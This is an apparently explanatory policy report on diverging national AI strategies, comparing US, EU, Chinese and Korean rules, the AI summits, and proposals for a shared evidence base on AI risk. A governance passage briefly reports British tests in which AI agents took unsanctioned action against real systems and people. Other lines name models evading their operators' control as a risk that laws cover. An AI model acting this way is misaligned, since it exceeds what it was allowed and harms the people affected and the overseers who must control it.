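# Diverging national AI strategies and the case for a shared evidence base on AI risk

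## What are national AI strategies, and what is a shared evidence base?

A national AI strategy is a government's stated plan for AI, covering what it will fund, where it wants people to use the technology, how it will protect national security, and which rules it intends to make. Dozens of governments now have one. Their rules differ and sometimes conflict, although they mostly apply to the same AI systems, which a few companies in the United States and China build for users everywhere. This is usually called fragmentation, meaning that jurisdictions (countries, the EU, US states) govern the same systems by different, unconnected or conflicting rules, tests and definitions.

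One proposed response to diverging national strategies is a shared evidence base, a common account of what AI systems can do, what harm they have caused and what researchers do not yet know. Governments would keep their own laws but start from this account.

### Strategies, laws and governance

Canada had the world's first national AI strategy, according to *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* by CIFAR, the research institute that administers the strategy. The federal government announced it on 22 March 2017, with 125 million Canadian dollars to enhance research and recruit talent, according to a *Media Release* (2017) from Amii, one of three AI institutes the strategy supports. The first phase funded research chairs, the institutes and training. Technical standards and business adoption became main pillars only in the current version, described in the *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*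 by ISED, the federal industry ministry.

Later strategies range more widely. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* covers 56 countries whose flagship strategies are listed in one online catalogue. Some of those governments give most weight to ethics, regulation and trust, and others to growth, public services, data infrastructure or workforce training. Strategies are also spreading beyond rich countries. More than half of those adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual data survey. Its editors warn that the count reflects the intentions governments have published and doesn't measure what they then did.

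Unlike a law, a strategy does not by itself bind companies. The White House published a strategy, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025. Two months later, California enacted a law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It codes individual provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the careful definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they matter least. The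 sample excludes the United States, China and anything related to defence, so the 22 percent is not a world average, but it is still a good reason not to treat the number of policy documents as a measure of regulation.

AI governance is the broadest of the three terms. It covers strategies and laws, as well as the everyday work of steering the technology through government purchasing, technical standards, company policies and testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that governments commissioned, notes that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such risk management remains voluntary. AI governance also includes the work of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen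 events across ten test runs in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Testing bodies can often do no more than publish such findings. In the sample of Schwab and colleagues, almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their results.

### General-purpose, frontier and open-weight models

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. An agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. A program that only plays chess is narrow AI. The distinction matters to lawmakers because thousands of products may be built on one general-purpose model and inherit its abilities and flaws. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to place duties on the company that trains the model, the businesses that use it, or both.

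A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because "today's" ties the threshold to the current best models, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model as more capable ones appear.

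An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) compares release methods and rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. Open weights appeal to governments that depend on foreign suppliers, because sensitive data can stay in the country and no company abroad can cut off access. But when one jurisdiction allows a release, every other jurisdiction has to deal with the consequences.

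### Four layers of shared evidence

A shared evidence base can have four layers rather than being a single document, and governments may share some layers without sharing the others.

The best-established example of a common definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as, roughly, a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Members added "content" in November 2023 to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images. OECD staff explained at the time that governments need a definition before they can legislate, and that their rules are more likely to work together across borders if they all use the same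 one.

No such agreement exists for the most capable models. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore fall into the EU's stricter tier but outside California's category. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rejects fixed thresholds and defines frontier AI by capability alone, so the same model might or might not count as frontier under its definition.

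Even a shared term can have different definitions. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs. They warn that the EU law defines the term differently, tying it to the high-impact capabilities of the models. Two officials could therefore agree that systemic risk is rising but mean different things.

**Comparable tests.** An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The United Nations panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions and noted that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Using the same questions everywhere would not be enough to make results comparable. Models do much better on hard reasoning problems when they can use more computing power before answering, and an agent with internet access can do things that the same agent cannot do without it. Two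 institutes could therefore test the same model under different conditions and get different but correct scores. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A foreign ministry can do little with that figure unless it knows which software was tested, which tools the agent had and how much time it was given.

**Incident records** document cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the OECD's monitor shows a sharper rise. Schwab and colleagues treat such counts as a sign of a rising pattern but not as a complete picture, which seems right, since counts can also grow because more people are reporting incidents.

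Defining an incident is also difficult. The OECD defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A near miss does not qualify. None of the nineteen events at the British institute would count as serious unless it caused harm on that scale, though many governments would surely want to know about them.

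**Syntheses of research.** A scientific assessment is a structured review in which appointed experts set out what existing research shows, what it does not show and where they disagree. The two main international assessments of AI are the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN panel, a group of 40 experts from every region. Both are meant to inform policy without recommending it, or in the panel's words, to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Both also start from what they call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early means relying on thin evidence but waiting may mean acting too late.

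This layer depends on the other three because experts can only summarise the tests and records that exist. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI harms remains limited for most risks.

### Sharing facts and sharing rules

Governments could adopt all four layers and still have no rule in common. The table gives an example of the difference for each layer.

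| Layer | What governments would share | What each would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Which models count as frontier models | Whether their makers need a licence, a published safety plan or nothing |
| Tests | How to measure a model's ability to break into computers | What score, if any, should delay a release |
| Incident records | What a record contains and how to count cases | Whether companies must report, and the penalty if they do not |
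| Syntheses | What the research supports and where experts disagree | Which risks deserve laws or public money |

Two governments could accept the same evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks and still adopt different policies. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and attackers associated with states are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the technology. One government that accepts both findings might require developers to test models for hacking ability before release and to block requests for attack code. Another might place no new duty on developers, but prosecute intruders under its existing computer-crime law and pay for AI tools that help hospitals and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

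Neither government has denied a fact. They may be making different guesses about who gains more, in which case better evidence could bring them closer. Or they may disagree about how much inconvenience to honest users is worth accepting to slow down criminals, which no amount of evidence can settle.

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, including the United States and China, put scientific evidence and national policy under separate items on their agenda. In the first, they commit to a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The second covers their "respective" national policies, and there they recognise that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

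Facts and rules can't be separated completely, especially in definitions. The thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations describe models, but they also determine which companies owe legal duties. The OECD's list of serious harms includes breaches of intellectual property law alongside deaths, which is as much a judgement about what matters as a description. A government that adopts a common definition may therefore also be accepting a little of someone else's policy.

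Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that shared scientific understanding was a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but that it does not guarantee cooperation.

### From the first strategy to the first UN report

National strategies came first, and the main efforts to build common evidence followed several years later:

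- March 2017: Canada announces its national AI strategy.
- May 2019: The OECD Council adopts its AI principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They are a political commitment and not legally binding.
- November 2023: Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorse the Bletchley Declaration, and the UK government commissions an expert review of the risks.
- May 2024: The reviewers present an interim version at a summit in Seoul, as Pouget and colleagues recount.
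- January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report appears.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly approves a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Stanford HAI.
- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appears, and the General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members.
- July 2026: The panel releases its preliminary report, days before governments meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

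UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the July launch that the science had arrived and added, "What we do with it is now up to all of us." It is unclear how much shared facts can do when rules, values and interests differ.

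## How far have national approaches to AI diverged?

As of late 2026, large jurisdictions differ most in what a company must do before it releases a powerful model, and much less in which dangers they worry about. China requires a security assessment and a government filing before a chatbot reaches the public. The EU requires testing and documentation but not prior approval. South Korea requires a risk assessment, enforced with small fines. The US has no federal statute on this and asks developers for early access to their models, while California and New York have their own laws, which the White House wants to override.

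### The United States

President Trump signed the main federal instrument, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which they may help the government choose. These partners receive the model before the public does, so the government may see it well over a month before its public release. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

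The order is almost entirely about cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, the focus of a Biden-era order that Trump rescinded in January 2025, to AI security. It also says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) adds that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the AI safety institutes, already has testing agreements with five developers. It is unclear whether the new access will contribute to that work or be separate from it.

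The Trump administration finished its detailed AI framework in August. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish it and that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Other countries therefore cannot read the rules that the leading AI power applies to its most capable models.

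The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that the scheme is voluntary, arguing that companies now need the government's consent in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. It released the model broadly in July, after the administration approved. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group, and Conner wrote both pieces, so they amount to one argument. But OpenAI's own statement supports the narrower claim that at least one leading company has held back a release at Washington's request, and the scheme was less voluntary in practice that summer than the text of the order suggests.

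State law is the other half of the American picture. Under California's SB 53, large developers must report on each new frontier model as well as publish their safety protocols, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The administration has tried several ways of overriding state laws:

- **Litigation.** An order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, as Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, points out, so the government has to win its cases. The Justice Department has since joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
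- **A White House plan for Congress.** The plan would take the regulation of frontier development away from the states but leave them child protection, consumer fraud, zoning and their own use of AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* calls this deregulatory core "narrow but consequential".
- **A bipartisan bill.** A House draft from June would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

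Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive, though they think a federal standard is now possible.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for general-purpose models, and in the summer of 2026 the two sets of rules moved in opposite directions.

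The EU's rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models had been required since August 2025 to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Commission could not penalize violations during the first year. Its AI Office instead held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrections. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

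The EU AI Office may lack the staff to use its powers well. The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The EU postponed its heaviest duties on uses of AI, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, marks students or scores borrowers. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties would have begun. It delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery were delayed by 12 months, to August 2028. According to the law's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were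 not in place on time, which made compliance harder than expected.

Some of the changes are permanent. The law narrows the definition of a safety component, which takes some AI in regulated products out of the high-risk class. It also weakens a duty to train staff, and it bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and those that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, an independent guide, therefore calls it misleading to say that the EU delayed the AI Act, and that seems right. For the next year, Europe's rules on hiring software will be closer to those of the United States than its reputation suggests, while its rules on frontier models will be further from them than they were before August.

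### China

China regulates AI through binding administrative rules, each for a type of service. The algorithm provisions of 2022 require companies whose recommendation systems can sway public opinion to file details of them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The generative AI measures of 2023 cover chatbots and image generators offered to the public in mainland China, and also require a security assessment for those that can sway public opinion. The measures exempt models that a company only studies or uses internally. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require a visible label on many kinds of AI-generated content and an identifier in the file's metadata.

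China's 2023 measures formally require an assessment and a filing rather than a licence, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to clear a chatbot before releasing it to the public. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, writes that the Chinese government holds "veto power over what AI products its citizens can access". This description is fair, although the institute uses it to warn the US government against vetting models in advance.

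The Chinese tests also cover different risks. The regulators' 2024 technical document for these assessments lists 31 safety risks, most of which concern what a model says, starting with content that threatens state power or socialist values. Severe misuse and loss of control appear mainly in voluntary documents. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites a framework from the standards committee TC260 that has a separate tier for the most advanced systems.

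### Other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Fattahi calls it the first binding comprehensive AI law in the Asia-Pacific region. Its strictest safety duties apply to systems that meet a combined test of computing power, capability and effect on society. The reference point for computing power is about 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

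Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that has no penalties and relies on official guidance and cooperation from companies. Britain leaves AI mostly to its existing regulators, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. India issued governance guidelines in late 2025 that rely on existing law. These countries are hard to classify. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, grouped Japan with South Korea, Germany and France as cautious countries that favour comprehensive rules, but in the same study described it as moving to a hybrid of the European and American models.

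According to Fattahi, a little over 70 countries have a national AI strategy, which would leave well over half of the UN's 193 members without one. People in those countries use the same chatbots as everyone else, and criminal and data-protection laws still apply there, but their governments often lack an office that could test a model or question its developer. The consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The lack of such offices may help explain the governments' choice.

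### One model in four jurisdictions

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, keeps the weights private and wants to release it as a public chatbot in the United States, the EU, China and South Korea on the same day. Its training compute exceeds the thresholds set by the EU, California and South Korea. The example is partly hypothetical, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer services in mainland China. The table omits duties to report incidents after release.

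| | United States | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Federal: an optional, classified cyber benchmark. California: the developer must follow its own published plan for assessing catastrophic risk | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks | Security assessment, largely of the model's answers | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
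| **File** | Federal: nothing compulsory. California: summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; technical documents on request | Algorithm details and assessment results, to the Cyberspace Administration | Results of the risk work, to the science ministry; large foreign firms name a local representative |
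| **Disclose** | California: a safety framework and a report on the new model | A summary of the training data; machine-readable marks on output | Visible labels and hidden identifiers on output | Notice to users that they are dealing with AI; labels on generated content |
| **Get approved** | No requirement in law, though officials have delayed releases in practice | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model later | Yes, in practice | No |

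Most of these duties differ without conflicting. One thorough study of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or escape its operators' control, would meet much of what the EU, California and South Korea require, though each would need different forms. A developer could also meet all three labelling regimes by putting a visible label and a hidden mark on every output. The practical drawback is delay, because a simultaneous launch has to wait for the slowest regulator, probably China's.

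The rules on content do conflict. The Chinese assessment requires a model to refuse or steer away from many political questions. A US order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, so a model tuned to pass the Chinese assessment would be hard to sell to them. A developer that wanted to sell in China and to US agencies would have to build two versions. Fattahi finds a second conflict in data law, between China's requirement that companies keep data in the country and the EU's conditions for sending personal data abroad.

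Secrecy might cause a third divergence between the US and EU, because the NSA's results are classified. If its benchmark revealed a dangerous hacking ability, the developer would have to give the European Commission a full assessment of that risk but might not be free to include the NSA's findings. The framework is unpublished, so nobody outside the process can tell whether it deals with this.

Fattahi expects EU requirements to become the effective ceiling for companies that operate worldwide. That is plausible for safety testing and documentation, but it doesn't hold for content in China or early access in Washington, where meeting the EU's standard doesn't help a developer.

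The penalties differ even more than the duties. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million for breaking the EU's rules on AI models, but at most $1 million per violation in California. South Korea's maximum fine would be negligible for a company of that size.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

While national rules were moving apart, governments met at a series of AI summits, and the list of signatories changed each time.

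The 28 countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration included both the United States and China. At Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of only ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. A larger group of 27 countries and the EU backed a ministerial statement, but China did not. The statement of intent still has some effect. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, and LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the decision as carrying out the commitment made in Seoul.

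GIGA counts over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries at the Paris summit in February 2025, compared with about 100 participants from 30 countries at Bletchley. Sixty-two countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had hosted the first summit, refused to sign.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States rejoined the signatories, and more than 80 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration of voluntary measures. That was the most signatories of any of the four summits. But the Bletchley declaration focused on the risks of frontier models, while the Paris and New Delhi declarations gave much more space to access, development and economic benefit. The increase in signatories is therefore poor evidence that countries increasingly agree on safety.

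### Rival groupings in 2026

The summits were open to both Washington and Beijing. In 2026 each also built a grouping of its own.

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit in June, bringing the total to 24. Tanner and colleagues report that the same meeting produced a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, signed by the United States and 34 other nations. The State Department is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would speed verified shipments of chips and minerals through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama.

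China's grouping is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. Its headquarters is tentatively in Shanghai.

The two groupings compete mainly over who supplies chips, models and infrastructure to whom, rather than over safety rules. Membership is therefore a poor guide to how a country regulates AI. The EU, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and began enforcing its AI rules against American developers in August.

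Countries still meet in common forums despite the rivalry. All 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a senior official. The adviser spoke about adoption and growth, while the EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

### Counting and comparing strategies

Fattahi's figures from January 2026 are the simplest measure of divergence. About 70 countries had an AI strategy, while about 27 had binding laws specific to AI. Fattahi gives no method or list, and the number with such laws depends heavily on what counts as AI-specific. Still, the ratio is consistent with Schwab and colleagues' finding that only a small share of provisions in their twenty jurisdictions had the force of law.

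In an analysis republished by Spill, Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers compared 56 national strategies more carefully. They scored the text of each country's latest strategy on eight themes. The scores are based on meaning rather than keywords, so two countries can get similar scores even if they use different words. They then grouped the countries with similar profiles.

The national strategies formed four clusters, which do not resemble American, European and Chinese blocs. China's strategy is grouped with those of India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore. The American strategy is grouped with Britain's and Australia's, but also with those of Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia. EU members are split between clusters. France and Germany are grouped with Saudi Arabia, while Italy, Sweden and Denmark are grouped with the United States.

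Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the three-bloc account will mislead anyone who uses it to predict where regulation is heading. Their own data has a similar weakness, because it measures what governments emphasise when they write about AI rather than what they require. Italy and the United States have similar strategies, yet Italy applies the AI Act and the United States has no comparable federal law. The results also depend on the choice of document, as they acknowledge. They used the American Action Plan of 2025, and the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the United States elsewhere on the map.

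Together, the measures suggest that governments want broadly similar things from AI, though their combinations of aims don't follow the usual alliances. The sharp differences are in binding law, and only a minority of countries have much of it.

### Where governments agree

The GCSP article makes the strongest claim of agreement, listing four risks as undisputed: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It cites laws, a bill, and safety frameworks from a Chinese laboratory and the Emirati company G42, but a company's policy does not establish its government's position. The article also promotes a report that calls for a global compact on these same risks.

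The legal texts still support much of the claim. The EU's code of practice tells developers to assess almost the same four risks. California's SB 53 covers weapons, models that evade control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but not manipulation. Executive Order 14409 deals only with cyber abilities, although the 2025 American strategy also called for evaluating biological and chemical risks. Every list includes cyberattacks, and nearly all include weapons. Manipulation and loss of control have less support, and GCSP itself calls loss of control the most debated of the four.

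The United States and China, though rivals, have agreed directly on some AI risks. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This was an announced intention, and it concerns outsiders whom both governments fear. Agreeing on limits to their own use of AI would be much harder.

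Governments and their advisers are also starting to sort risks in similar ways. The International AI Safety Report divides them into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the Center for American Progress uses the same categories in an argument about US domestic law. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a closed meeting of officials and specialists in July saw views of AI risk converging across international forums, in part because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. This is weak evidence, because the remarks were anonymous and the participants work professionally on cooperation, but it is consistent with the legal texts.

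Protecting children may be the least contested subject, and it gets less attention than catastrophic risks. G7 leaders agreed in June on coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material. The EU has banned AI systems that produce it, and the White House wants Congress to legislate on child safety while letting states also act.

Governments agree less on which models deserve scrutiny and who should examine them. GCSP sees a consensus forming around a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> training operations, and South Korea, TC260's framework and the bipartisan House draft all come close to it. The EU, which has the strictest enforceable rules for such models, set a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Most of these governments also want powerful models tested before release. In Europe, the developer runs the tests and the Commission can check them. In China, a company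 has to satisfy the internet regulator, mostly about content. In the United States, the NSA sets the federal benchmark, which is classified.

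## Why do governments choose different approaches?

Governments may set different rules for the same AI systems because they disagree about facts, hold different values or have different interests. Factual disagreements are about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Disagreements about values are about how to weigh speed, rights, order and safety against one another. Governments' interests depend on who gains and who loses from a rule.

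Suppose three governments oppose a ban on releasing the most capable open-weight models. The first doubts that such a model would help anyone build a biological weapon. The second accepts that it might help a little, but cares more about researchers' freedom to inspect and alter models. The third wants to protect a national company that gives its models away. A convincing experiment showing that these models help people build weapons could win over the first government, but it would do little to change the third's position. Disputes can be roughly classified by whether new evidence, a change in priorities, or a change in who gains and loses from the policy would end them.

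Real disputes are harder to classify, because officials rarely admit to self-interest and often accuse others of it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. In his view, the company's warnings about danger disguised a commercial interest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes nearly the opposite accusation, that officials and AI firms invoke national security to keep rules light. Either accusation could be right about particular people. But a company can profit from a true warning, so exposing a motive doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

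### Position in the industry

The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations panel. The research group Epoch AI published the same shares for May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines remotely.

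Other measures put China's share lower. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, but this excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates make up roughly a third of China's total. China's share is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, but the American lead is large on every measure.

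This concentration gives governments different interests. Most of the direct costs of a strict rule for frontier developers fall on companies in the United States and China, while people everywhere benefit if the rule prevents a disaster. A government with no frontier developer can regulate frontier models at little cost to its own industry. The EU is stricter than the United States, which is consistent with this reasoning.

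The explanation fits other countries poorly. China has many of the leading developers but still requires companies to get clearance before they release a chatbot. The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no frontier developer to protect, yet they put few of their provisions into binding law. Countries that depend on foreign models have their own reason to keep rules light, because a supplier might otherwise launch late or stay away. GIGA expects permissive countries to attract more business but also more misuse. The lack of an AI industry can therefore be a reason for or against regulation.

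### Military and economic rivalry

American policymakers routinely cite the race with China as a reason for light rules at home, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In Executive Order 14409, Trump attributed the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

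The argument rests partly on an interest in staying ahead and partly on a factual claim that safety rules would slow American companies enough for them to lose their lead. Researchers could test at least part of that claim. If the United States has about seven times China's computing power, a 30-day wait before a release seems unlikely to decide the race. The wait could still matter if the best Chinese models are only a few months behind, since a large lead in computing power may not mean a large lead in models.

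Rivalry can also lead to tighter control. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that treating AI as a race pushes companies to advance but also ties their products to national security, which encourages the government to shut out foreigners and even to review and license American models. Both happened in Washington in 2026.

Some of this control extended to allies. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A wish to decide who sees American models first explains the request better than rivalry with China, which gives little reason to keep models from British testers.

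### Company lobbying

The clearest example of company lobbying came in May 2026. The White House had invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. The signing was called off hours beforehand, after a top adviser and some technology executives objected, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Trump said the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China". In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein stress that the companies had little to fear from the order, because its text disclaimed any mandatory authority. Rozenshtein is not a neutral observer, since Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff.

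Twelve days later Trump signed an order after all. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that its text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. The signed order allows developers to share a model for up to 30 days before release, whereas Jones Walker's lawyers, in Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, had described a proposal that allowed up to 90. Successful lobbying could explain the difference. But Axios also reported that Trump hadn't really wanted to regulate AI in the first place, so he may already have agreed with the executives before they lobbied him.

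AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* links lobbying to rivalry with China. It calls the story of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because the story wins them government patronage. If so, the national interest that governments cite is partly those companies' interest.

Companies can quickly change what they want from governments. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by late June, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. A company may prefer no rules to strict ones but still prefer strict written rules to unpredictable orders.

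### Legal tradition

Governments also regulate AI with the legal tools they already have. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for this pattern in official EU, American and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They measured which pairs of terms appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict.

The term most closely tied to "safety" in the EU texts was "health", a term from product law. In the American texts it was "robustness", an engineering term, and in the Chinese texts, where one word covers both safety and security, it was "stability". The terms most central to enforcement were conformity assessment in the EU, sectors such as education and employment in the United States, and generated content and its labelling in China.

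Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of society's infrastructure. They also argue that the three regulate different things, and that coordination fails for this reason rather than because their values differ.

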